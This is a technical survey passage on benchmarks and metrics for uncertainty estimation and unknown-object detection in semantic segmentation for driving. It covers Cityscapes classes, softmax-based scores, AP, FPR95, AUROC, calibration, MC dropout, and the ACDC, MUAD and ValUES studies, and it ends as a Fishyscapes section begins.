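# Benchmarks for uncertainty and unknown-object detection in semantic segmentation for driving

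## What the benchmarks test and how they score it

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image with one class from a fixed list, such as road, car or sky. A driving system can use the resulting map of labels to find the drivable surface and the people and vehicles on it. Neural networks now segment images very accurately for the classes in their training data.

For each pixel, the network computes one number for each class on its list, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. No class stands for "none of these", so an object outside the list always gets one of the existing labels. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene with a tiger in it. The segmentation model, which had no tigers in its training data, labelled the animal "person" with high confidence. A car should brake for a person, so this mistake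 was less dangerous than labelling a mattress "road" would be.

The benchmarks test whether a model can flag which of its labels should not be trusted. Each one consists of images, annotations and a rule for scoring a method's output, so that researchers can rank methods.

### Cityscapes and its 19 classes

Most of these benchmarks take their known classes from a single dataset, Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes street scenes filmed from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, over spring, summer and autumn. The dataset has 5,000 images labelled in fine detail, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Of these, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for a test set whose labels are kept private. The paper defines 30 classes but leaves out those too rare to score, which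 leaves 19. Eight cover people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), and eleven cover the surroundings (road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign, traffic light, sky, terrain and vegetation).

The list has lasted. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) still counts as unknown whatever falls outside those 19 classes.

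Annotators could also mark a region "void" if they were unsure what it showed, and void pixels count neither in training nor in scoring. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of all pixels, and on 98% once Cordts and colleagues left out the void ones. Void pixels are hard to use in tests of unknown-object detection because a network has seen them many times without learning a class for them, so they are neither fully known nor new. Benchmark designers mostly exclude them from these tests too.

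### Four questions about a pixel

A warning signal could answer several questions, and papers often run them together.

- Is this pixel misclassified? A patch of sidewalk carries the label "road". A correct label exists and the model missed it.
- Does this pixel belong to an unknown object? The tiger fits none of the 19 classes, so every available label is wrong.
- Is there an obstacle on the road? A stopped car and a lost mattress both count, although "car" is a known class.
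- Has the whole scene shifted? Snow, darkness or a different camera can change every pixel while the classes stay the same.

Unknown objects, obstacles and model errors do not always coincide. A cow in a field beside the road is an unknown object but not an obstacle, and in thick fog a model may mislabel half of an image that contains no unknown objects. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, already separated detecting errors from detecting inputs unlike the training data. For segmentation, Blum and colleagues point out that a misclassified pixel can have several causes, including sensor noise, a novel object and a change in how common each class is. Counting mistakes alone does not show which of these a method detected.

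*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) argues for testing obstacle detection because class boundaries are sometimes too fuzzy to settle what is unknown (is a rickshaw a car?), and a driving system needs a clear road regardless of what is blocking it. But its obstacle images do not really separate detecting obstacles from detecting unknown objects, because the chosen obstacles, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, also fall outside the Cityscapes classes.

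Domain shift, a change in place, camera, light or weather, tends to affect tests meant to measure something else. Cordts and colleagues avoided heavy rain and snow when they recorded Cityscapes, but a network they tested still scored 4.5 points higher on images from cold, cloudy days than on the whole test set. Chan and colleagues collected 85 extra images of night scenes and extreme weather but left them out of their numerical experiments because the shift was too large. The most extreme example is WildDash, a benchmark of difficult driving scenes that includes some images that are entirely out of place, such as pictures of a beach.

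Papers define "anomaly" differently. Chan and colleagues call an object an anomaly if it fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in a strange colour does not qualify. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, use the word for rare instances within the known distribution, such as an odd type of vehicle, and keep "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for objects from unknown categories. They acknowledge that the literature has no agreed definition. Here, "unknown object" means an object that fits none of the known classes, and "obstacle" means anything on the drivable surface that is not road, whether or not it fits a known class. "Anomaly" appears only in the names of datasets and methods.

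### Two scores that come free with the network

An OOD score is a number for each pixel that should be high on unknown objects and low elsewhere. The two simplest ones reuse the softmax probabilities. Write $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the network's raw outputs at one pixel, with $K = 19$ for Cityscapes. The softmax gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}.$$

Maximum softmax probability looks only at the winning class, and softmax entropy at the whole distribution:

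$$s_{\max} = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{ent}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

Suppose the top class gets probability 0.5 at two pixels. At the first pixel, one other class gets the remaining 0.5, while at the second, the other 18 classes share it equally. The first score is 0.5 for both pixels, but the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 for the first and 2.14 for the second. Only entropy therefore distinguishes uncertainty between two classes from uncertainty across all of them. More elaborate scores include Bayesian ones that measure how much predictions vary across many versions of the network.

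Softmax probabilities make poor confidence estimates. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential function in softmax, which turns a small change in the raw outputs into a large change in the probabilities. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, so the scores were quite useful for ranking images even though they were meaningless as probabilities. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still describes maximum softmax probability as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat.

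### Why the benchmarks use a substitute task

Uncertainty has no ground truth to compare against, because annotators cannot say how uncertain a model should have been at each pixel. Blum and colleagues therefore judge uncertainty estimates indirectly, by how well they detect unknown objects. Annotators label each pixel as unknown, known or void. A threshold on the uncertainty score divides the pixels into flagged and unflagged, and the benchmark measures how well this division matches the unknown and known labels, ignoring void pixels. The format has hardly changed since. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows ground truth with the same three values for its test images.

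If a benchmark's street images and unknown objects are both public, a developer can train a classifier to tell those streets from those objects. That classifier may score very well, and the score alone would not distinguish it from a method that detects anything unfamiliar. Blum and colleagues kept most of their test data hidden for this reason.

### Average precision, FPR95 and AUROC

All the usual detection metrics start from four counts. Flagged unknown pixels are true positives (TP), flagged known pixels are false positives (FP), missed unknown pixels are false negatives (FN), and the rest are true negatives (TN). From these:

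$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

Lowering the threshold flags more pixels, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. Average precision (AP, also written AUPRC or AuPRC) is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the unknown pixels, so lower is better. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the probability that a random unknown pixel scores higher than a random known one. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of the whole test set before computing any metric, so one large object can outweigh many small ones. Chan and colleagues add scores per connected region to correct for this.

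An example shows how differently the metrics behave. In the obstacle images of Chan and colleagues, an average of 0.12% of the pixels are unknown. In an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, that share is about 2,517 of 2,097,152 pixels, or a square roughly 50 pixels wide. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these unknown pixels at a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
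| Unknown pixels | 2,391 | 126 | 2,517 |
| Known pixels | 104,732 | 1,989,903 | 2,094,635 |

Precision is 2,391 out of 107,123, or about 2%, so nearly 98 of every 100 flagged pixels show something ordinary. The detector's AUROC is still at least 90%, because any curve through that point encloses at least 0.95 × 0.95 of the unit square. Hendrycks and Gimpel label that range "Excellent" in a footnote, which warns that the scale is debatable. The false positive rate looks low because it divides the false alarms by two million known pixels, while precision compares them with the 2,391 unknown pixels the detector correctly flagged.

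Excluding pixels from scoring as void also affects precision. The obstacle test scores only the road, about 39% of the image, and treats the rest as void. With the same two rates on that smaller area, the detector would flag about 41,000 known pixels, and its precision would rise to 5.5% without any improvement in the detector.

Random scores flag the same fraction of known and unknown pixels at any threshold. Their precision and AP therefore both equal the share of pixels that are unknown, which is 0.12% in the example, while their AUROC is 50%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the general formula for this precision as P / (P + N), with P positives and N negatives.

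The AP expected by chance depends on the share of unknown pixels, so raw AP values from different datasets are hard to compare and can be very misleading. Chan and colleagues report an AP of 28.0% for maximum softmax probability on their anomaly images and 15.7% on their obstacle images. Unknown pixels make up about 14% of the scored area in the anomaly set and about 0.3% in the obstacle set. The anomaly result is therefore only twice the chance level and the obstacle result about fifty times it, though neither is good enough for driving.

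AP is a fair way to compare scores within one dataset, but the result depends heavily on what they are used to detect. Blum and colleagues used a single unmodified network to compute softmax entropy and a density score, which measures how closely a pixel's internal features resemble those of the training images. Entropy and density found misclassified pixels about equally well, with APs of 68.4% and 68.0%. But density was much better at finding objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes, with an AP of 44.0% compared with 15.4% for entropy.

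### Is AP the right metric?

Blum and colleagues reject metrics based on the ROC curve because known pixels so heavily outnumber unknown ones, and Shoeb and colleagues prefer AP for the same reason. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general principle. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly drawn positive. They prove that

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - P(\text{negative})\;\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

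The extra denominator is the share of all samples that score above $t$. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there weigh heavily in AP, whereas AUROC weighs all false alarms equally. Swapping two neighbouring samples that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AP more the higher they rank. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes are harmful. They say that if missing a positive is far worse than a false alarm, the metric should favour correcting mistakes among low-scoring samples.

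A car approaching an object it has failed to flag is in that situation, so the argument is a reason not to use AP as the only metric for driving. The experiments used synthetic data and tables of personal records rather than images, but the theorem does not depend on the kind of data. It also does not make AUROC adequate, at least for someone who wants to know how many alarms will be false.

FPR95 fills part of the gap because it depends on how the detector scores the hardest unknown pixels. AP and FPR95 can rank the same method very differently. On one road-obstacle test, Shoeb and colleagues list a method called LR with the second-best AP in the table, 83.7%, but an FPR95 of 100%, which means that catching 95% of the obstacle pixels would require flagging the entire road. Rankings still usually follow AP. The 2025 training-free paper places its own larger model, with an AP of 50.0% and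 an FPR95 of 61.6%, above an older method with an AP of 45.1% and an FPR95 of 44.6%, although sorting by FPR95 would reverse their order.

FPR95 has the same weakness as AUROC because it is a single point on the same curve. In the example above, an FPR95 of 5%, which sounds respectable, meant a precision of 2%. For half of the flagged pixels to be correct detections, FPR95 would have to fall to about 0.11%.

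### Calibration and segmentation accuracy

AP, FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score changes none of them. Calibration concerns the values themselves: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps weighted by bin size:

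$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared two networks on a standard set of small photographs. An old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a modern 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident.

Good calibration does not imply good detection. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every pixel and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell mistakes from correct predictions. The definition of calibration also fits unknown objects awkwardly. No label on the list is correct for a tiger, so any confidence above zero is too high.

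The last metric, mean intersection over union (mIoU), measures ordinary segmentation. For each class, intersection over union (IoU) is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of pixels that carry the label in the prediction, the ground truth or both, or TP / (TP + FP + FN), where the counts now refer to that class. mIoU is the mean over the classes. Cordts and colleagues warn that it favours objects that cover a large area. It also doesn't measure how well a model handles unknown objects, because void pixels are excluded and a model can label whatever is there "person" or "road" without lowering its score.

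Benchmarks for unknown objects report mIoU mainly to show how much a detection method reduces segmentation accuracy on the known classes. Blum and colleagues added void as a twentieth class, to which the network could assign unfamiliar objects. On pasted objects, this method reached an AP of 45.0%, compared with 12.9% for maximum softmax probability, but the retraining lowered mIoU on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 70.4%.

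## Does uncertainty mark the model's own mistakes? Bayesian tests, ACDC, MUAD and ValUES

Maximum softmax probability and softmax entropy come from one run of one network, so if the network assigns high probability to a wrong class, both scores indicate low uncertainty. Bayesian methods compare the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data reasonably well. These networks should agree on pixels that resemble the training data and disagree where that data doesn't determine the label. In segmentation, the early quantitative tests of this idea used ordinary mistakes, such as a truck labelled "bus", and tests on unknown objects came later.

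### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

The Bayesian posterior is the probability distribution over a network's weights given the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers draw a few samples from an approximation.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout gets those samples from one trained network. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on, and argued that each run then amounts to a draw from an approximate posterior. Running one image through the network $T$ times gives $T$ slightly different sets of class probabilities for every pixel. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty.

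A deep ensemble is a cruder method, in which developers train several networks separately and run all of them on the image. Both methods are slow because ten samples require about ten runs, and the ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training.

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, added MC dropout to DeepLab-v3+, a widely used segmentation network. Dropout after every layer made training too slow, so they inserted four dropout layers in the middle of the network, each dropping half of its inputs. They also tried Concrete dropout, a variant in which the network learns the dropout rates during training. These changes lowered accuracy little or not at all. On the Cityscapes validation images, the original network and the Concrete version both reached an mIoU of 79.1%, and the MC dropout version reached 78.1%.

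### Splitting the entropy in two

The literature usually distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image, for instance from sensor noise or an object that hides part of another. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

With several samples, the entropy of a prediction splits into two matching parts. Let $p^{(t)}$ be the class probabilities at one pixel in sample $t$, let $\bar{p}$ be their average over the $T$ samples, and let $H$ be entropy. Then

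$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\text{MI}}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\bigl(p^{(t)}\bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual samples. The mutual information (MI) between the predicted class and the weights measures how much the samples disagree. Two cases, each with two classes and two samples, show the difference (figures are rounded).

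| Samples | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the samples | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the top row, each sample gives a fairly high probability to one class, but the samples favor different classes. In the bottom row, both samples divide the probability between the two classes. The averaged prediction is the same in both rows, so predictive entropy cannot distinguish them. An ordinary network gives only one sample, so its mutual information is always zero.

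The formula for mutual information in the Fishyscapes paper, by Blum and colleagues, subtracts the sum of $p \log p$ from the predictive entropy. That sum is negative, so it has to be added, as in Mukhoti and Gal. As printed, the formula would give 1.02 for the top row and 1.39 for the bottom one. Neither value is possible, because mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, and the two rows are also in the wrong order. The text calls the quantity mutual information, so this is probably a misprint and not a different measure.

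### Scoring uncertainty by patches

Mukhoti and Gal wanted to measure how well a model's uncertainty matches its mistakes. They assume that a model should be accurate where it is confident but may be right or wrong where it is uncertain. They divide each image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, because uncertain pixels tend to form regions. A patch is accurate if more than half of its pixels have the correct label. It is uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds the mean over the validation images. Suppose 1,000 patches divide as follows.

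| | Certain | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 760 | 160 | 920 |
| Inaccurate | 16 | 64 | 80 |

Three measures follow from these counts:

- p(accurate given certain) is the share of certain patches that are accurate, 760 / 776 = 97.9%.
- p(uncertain given inaccurate) is the share of inaccurate patches that the model flagged, 64 / 80 = 80%.
- PAvPU, short for "patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty", is the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, (760 + 64) / 1,000 = 82.4%.

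On the Cityscapes validation images, the measures came out as follows.

| Network and uncertainty score | p(accurate given certain) | p(uncertain given inaccurate) | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 95.3% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| MC dropout, predictive entropy | 98.7% | 89.6% | 78.6% |
| Concrete dropout, predictive entropy | 99.1% | 91.4% | 80.3% |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 96.3% | 67.2% | 82.7% |
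| Concrete dropout, mutual information | 96.7% | 70.7% | 85.3% |

With predictive entropy, MC dropout flagged about 90% of the inaccurate patches, compared with 71% for the ordinary network. After temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant to correct overconfidence, all three networks had nearly the same expected calibration error, between 0.016 and 0.018. Mukhoti and Gal conclude that calibration error does not show which model to choose, and recommend reporting their own measures in addition to accuracy scores such as mIoU.

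PAvPU is hard to trust, though. In the example with 1,000 patches, a model that never signalled uncertainty would score 92%, almost ten points more than the model that flagged most of its mistakes. The real results have the same problem. The MC dropout network labelled 95.3% of pixels correctly. An inaccurate patch has at least half of its pixels wrong, so at most about 9.4% of patches can have been inaccurate. Never signalling uncertainty would therefore have given a PAvPU of at least 90%, which no row of the table reaches. PAvPU is also higher for mutual information than for predictive entropy, even though mutual information missed about a third of the inaccurate patches.

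The share of mistakes caught is more useful, but it should be reported with the number of false alarms. The published figures imply that about 20% of all patches were accurate but still flagged by MC dropout with predictive entropy. At least 70% of its alarms were therefore false. Many of these were probably at the edges of people and cars, where the paper's uncertainty maps show high predictive entropy. Mutual information was high mainly inside objects that confused the model, such as the bonnet of the recording car.

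The experiment is good evidence that predictive entropy from dropout finds a model's mistakes on streets like those in its training data. It is weaker evidence that mutual information measures missing knowledge, because all of the test images came from the same dataset as the training images and contained no deliberately added unknown objects.

### ACDC: low confidence where people could not tell

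*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides a reference for uncertainty in bad weather by having annotators mark the places where they could not recognise anything. The dataset has 4,006 images from Switzerland, about a thousand each for fog, night, rain and snow, labelled with the 19 Cityscapes classes. The team drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match each difficult image to a clear one of roughly the same view.

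Annotators labelled each difficult image in two stages. They first looked at the image alone and left blank any pixel that they could not assign to a class with certainty. They then used the clear image and the surrounding video to fill in blanks where they could and correct mistakes. Pixels whose label changed between the stages are "invalid", meaning that their content was not recognisable from the difficult image alone, such as a snow-covered patch that turns out to be road. Pixels that were still unclear after the second stage are excluded from training and scoring. Both stages together took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

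A model must output a confidence between 0 and 1 for each pixel as well as a label. At a given threshold, every pixel with lower confidence is withdrawn. A withdrawn pixel is a true invalid (TI) if the annotators marked it invalid, and a false invalid (FI) if they did not. Uncertainty-aware IoU adds these to the usual counts for each class:

$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}.$$

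The benchmark averages the result over thresholds from 0 to 1. Suppose an image has 1,000 road pixels, 200 of them invalid. A model labels 780 of the clear pixels and 80 of the invalid ones "road", with no false positives, so its ordinary IoU is 86%. If it withdraws exactly the 200 invalid pixels, UIoU rises to 98%. If it instead withdraws 100 clear pixels that it had labelled correctly, UIoU falls to 76%.

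This rule rewards a model for matching human uncertainty, not for reporting low confidence where its own prediction is wrong. A model that mislabels a clearly visible pedestrian and reports low confidence there still loses points because the pixel becomes a false invalid, even though that low confidence would give a car the warning it needs.

Sakaridis and colleagues compared three kinds of confidence on the same networks. The results for DeepLab-v3+, in per cent, are typical.

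| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| The annotators' own mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

Assigning full confidence to every pixel scored higher overall than softmax confidence for all three networks compared. A method trained on the invalid masks also scored lower than constant confidence, at 52.0% against 53.0%. Confidence taken from the annotators' mask scored higher, with the largest gain at night.

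Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax is a poor stand-in for confidence. Averaging over thresholds may explain part of the drop in score. A clear pixel with a correct label and a confidence of 0.8 counts as a false invalid at every threshold above 0.8, which is a fifth of them. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be penalized this way, so a low score doesn't prove that the confidence values are in the wrong order. The BRAVO challenge later reused ACDC's images with different metrics.

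### MUAD: weather and new classes in one synthetic dataset

Real images rarely allow researchers to change one source of uncertainty and keep the rest fixed. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MUAD*, therefore rendered 10,413 street scenes with a physics-based simulator. The 3,420 training and 492 validation images show only normal weather, by day and by night, and leave out nine classes: train, motorcycle, bicycle, bear, cow, deer, moose, food stand and garbage bag. The 6,501 test images fall into seven sets:

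- normal scenes (551 images)
- normal scenes with the sun directly overhead (102)
- scenes with the nine held-out classes (1,668)
- moderate fog, rain or snow (605)
- heavy fog, rain or snow (602)
- moderate weather with held-out classes (1,552)
- heavy weather with held-out classes (1,421)

MUAD's design is based on the hypothesis that unfamiliar weather causes aleatoric uncertainty, while new classes or unfamiliar-looking objects cause epistemic uncertainty. The claim about weather is doubtful. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the kind that more data removes, and MUAD's training set has no fog, rain or snow, so a model's trouble with them is at least partly a lack of knowledge. Training on such conditions can help a lot. On ACDC, DeepLab-v3+ scored an mIoU of 41.6% after training on Cityscapes and 70.0% after training on ACDC's own difficult images.

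Franchi and colleagues tested an ordinary network with maximum softmax probability, MC dropout and deep ensembles. Calibration got much worse in heavy weather, with the expected calibration error of the ordinary DeepLab-v3+ rising from 0.014 on normal scenes to 0.46. Its mIoU in heavy weather was only 22.5%. The AUROC for detecting the held-out classes with the same network design was as follows:

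| Method | Normal weather | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.862 | 0.635 | 0.602 |
| MC dropout | 0.844 | 0.751 | 0.686 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.871 | 0.654 | 0.610 |

The ensemble was slightly ahead in clear conditions, but MC dropout was clearly ahead in bad ones, so testing only in good weather would have led to the wrong choice for rain. All three methods were far from usable in heavy weather, with average precision around 0.11. These accuracy, calibration and detection scores do not separate the two parts of uncertainty, so they cannot confirm that weather raises one part and new classes raise the other.

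It is also unclear how far results on MUAD carry over to photographs. A network trained on MUAD reached an mIoU of 16.7% on Cityscapes, or 32.1% after the colours of the MUAD images were matched to those of Cityscapes. A network trained on Cityscapes itself reached 76.8%. Franchi and colleagues find it encouraging that methods rank similarly on MUAD and on real data. The UNCV challenge at the 2023 ICCV computer vision conference used MUAD.

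### ValUES: do the two kinds really separate?

*ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It found that many papers claim to measure one kind without checking that they do. To show that a score captures aleatoric uncertainty, a test needs several annotators per image, so that their disagreement can serve as the reference. To show that a score captures epistemic uncertainty, it needs images that differ from the training data in a known way. *ValUES* lists Mukhoti and Gal's experiment among those without such images.

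ValUES uses toy, medical and driving data. The toy set contains three-dimensional spheres and cubes, with blurred borders and three simulated annotators to create ambiguity, and changes of colour, shape or position to create a shift. The medical set consists of lung scans in which four annotators outlined each nodule, and the shift is from one type of nodule to another. For driving, ValUES trains models on images from the video game GTA5 and uses Cityscapes as the shifted data. It creates ambiguity by randomly switching the labels of five classes, including road, car and person, to an alternative class with a probability of one third.

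Aleatoric measures should follow the annotators' disagreement and ignore the shift, while epistemic measures should respond to the shift and ignore the disagreement. Kahl and colleagues tested for sensitivity to disagreement by correlating the uncertainty maps with maps of disagreement. They tested for sensitivity to the shift by using AUROC to measure how well an image's uncertainty score separates shifted from unshifted images.

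| Question | Theory | Toy shapes | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do aleatoric measures capture ambiguity? | yes | yes | partially | partially |
| Do epistemic measures capture ambiguity? | no | no | often yes | no |
| Do epistemic measures capture the shift? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Do aleatoric measures capture the shift? | no | depends on the ambiguity in the data | partially | mostly not |

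The split worked on the toy data but only partly on real images. Epistemic measures detected the shift everywhere, and their advantage over the other measures grew as the ordinary data became more ambiguous. On the lung scans, where annotators disagreed mostly about borders, the epistemic measures often responded to the ambiguity as well.

The encouraging street-scene results come from an easy test. The shift from video game images to photographs changes every pixel, and whole roads are labeled as something else a third of the time, which doesn't happen with real annotators. Even so, methods varied greatly in how well their aleatoric measures matched the ambiguity. Stochastic segmentation networks, which learn to output several plausible label maps for one image, captured it well. Most other methods put too much uncertainty on object borders.

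The study also addressed a dispute about test-time augmentation, which runs a network on several altered copies of an image, such as flipped ones, and compares the outputs. Two well-known papers had presented it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, while another had claimed it measures epistemic uncertainty. In these tests it behaved much like an ensemble, so Kahl and colleagues conclude that it mainly captures epistemic uncertainty.

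### From pixels to a verdict on the whole image

Some decisions, such as whether to send an image to a human for checking, concern the whole image, so the pixel scores have to be combined into a single number. Kahl and colleagues compared three ways of doing this: adding up all the scores, taking the highest sum found in any small window, and averaging only the scores above a threshold.

The way pixel scores are combined can reverse the ranking of two images. For example, one image might have a solid block of 10 by 10 pixels that each score 1, and another might have 10,000 pixels along object edges that each score 0.05. Adding up all pixels gives 100 for the block and 500 for the edges, so the image with the harmless edges ranks as more uncertain. Adding up only the pixels within a 10 by 10 window still gives 100 for the block, but at most 5 for the edges.

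In images with a single object, the plain sum of pixel uncertainties grew with the size of the object, so Kahl and colleagues used it only for street scenes, where it did best in choosing images for annotation. The best aggregation depended on the dataset. On one of the lung-scan shifts, changing the aggregation affected detection more than changing the method or the uncertainty measure did. Earlier comparisons that used the same crude average for every baseline may therefore reflect the averaging more than the methods.

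They then tested the scores on five practical tasks.

| Task | Best kind of uncertainty | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting images from a shifted source | epistemic | ensembles; stochastic networks on street scenes |
| Choosing images to annotate next | mostly epistemic | varies by dataset |
| Detecting badly segmented images | total on unshifted data, otherwise varies | ensembles, then test-time augmentation |
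| Calibration | total | MC dropout, stochastic networks |
| Reproducing annotators' disagreement | aleatoric | stochastic networks |

Detecting badly segmented images is the task closest to finding a model's own mistakes. Total uncertainty performed above average at this task on unshifted data, which fits Mukhoti and Gal's finding that predictive entropy catches more errors than mutual information. Mistakes can come from ambiguity or ignorance, and a score that covers only one will miss some of them. But aleatoric uncertainty did even better on street scenes, and epistemic uncertainty did even better on lung scans. Kahl and colleagues suggest that ambiguity was the main source of failure in the street scenes because labels were switched over large areas.

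Kahl and colleagues doubt that pixel-level failure detection has a plausible use, since people review whole inputs. That holds for a hospital, where a radiologist can look at a scan again. A moving car has no such reviewer, and a local warning about the lane ahead is more useful than a poor score for the whole image.

### Work since 2025

Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the two usual kinds of uncertainty is not universally accepted across disciplines. Some researchers add a third kind, distributional uncertainty, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Blum and colleagues had already cited Malinin and Gales's argument that the two usual kinds only make sense for inputs that match the training distribution.

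Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimate the third kind without repeated runs. For each pixel, their network outputs two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which represent the evidence that the pixel is known and that it is unknown. They define a Beta distribution over the probability that the pixel is known, with variance

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

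With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the variance is 0.083, and with $\alpha = \beta = 10$ it is 0.012. The expected probability is one half in both cases, but larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent more evidence, so the variance distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

On objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes, a version of this method reached an average precision of 56.3%, compared with 19.4% for MC dropout and 19.7% for plain softmax entropy. On real objects from the Lost and Found dataset, it reached 11.6%, slightly below the 12.6% of a simple score based on the size of the raw outputs. Training also used 46,751 images with stand-in unknown objects, so the gain on pasted objects may not come from the third kind of uncertainty.

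MC dropout and softmax entropy performed almost equally on all four datasets in that comparison. In the baseline results for three datasets in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025), softmax entropy had higher average precision than both MC dropout and an ensemble. This is compatible with the good results for ensembles in ValUES, where the task was to recognise whole images from another source. Finding a small object in an otherwise ordinary street is harder, because any uncertain border in the scene can be mistaken for it.

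*Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) reports this competition on a small subset of MUAD. An ensemble's predictive entropy was high along object edges in general, and its AUROC for unknown objects was 0.812. A single-run score reached 0.854 and covered the objects more evenly. It combined the size of the raw outputs with how closely a pixel's internal features followed the main patterns in the training data. The ensemble still did better when the threshold had to catch nearly every unknown pixel, the setting a cautious driving system would most likely use.

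## Fishyscapes: objects pasted into street scenes and objects found on real roads

To test whether a detector finds unknown objects, researchers need street images that contain some. They can photograph objects on real roads, but labelling the photos is slow and expensive. They can also paste cut-out objects into existing images, which is cheap but can leave traces in the picture. Fishyscapes includes both kinds of image. Some detectors did much better on its pasted objects than on its real ones, partly because they were detecting traces of the pasting.

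### Small hazards and whole-image outliers

The real objects come from LostAndFound, a dataset that Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues recorded to test the detection of small hazards and lost cargo. It has 112 stereo video sequences from 13 street settings, with 37 types of obstacle (*Lost and Found*, 2016). The sequences include uneven roads, distant objects and strong changes of light. The official test set has 1,203 images (*Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, 2021).

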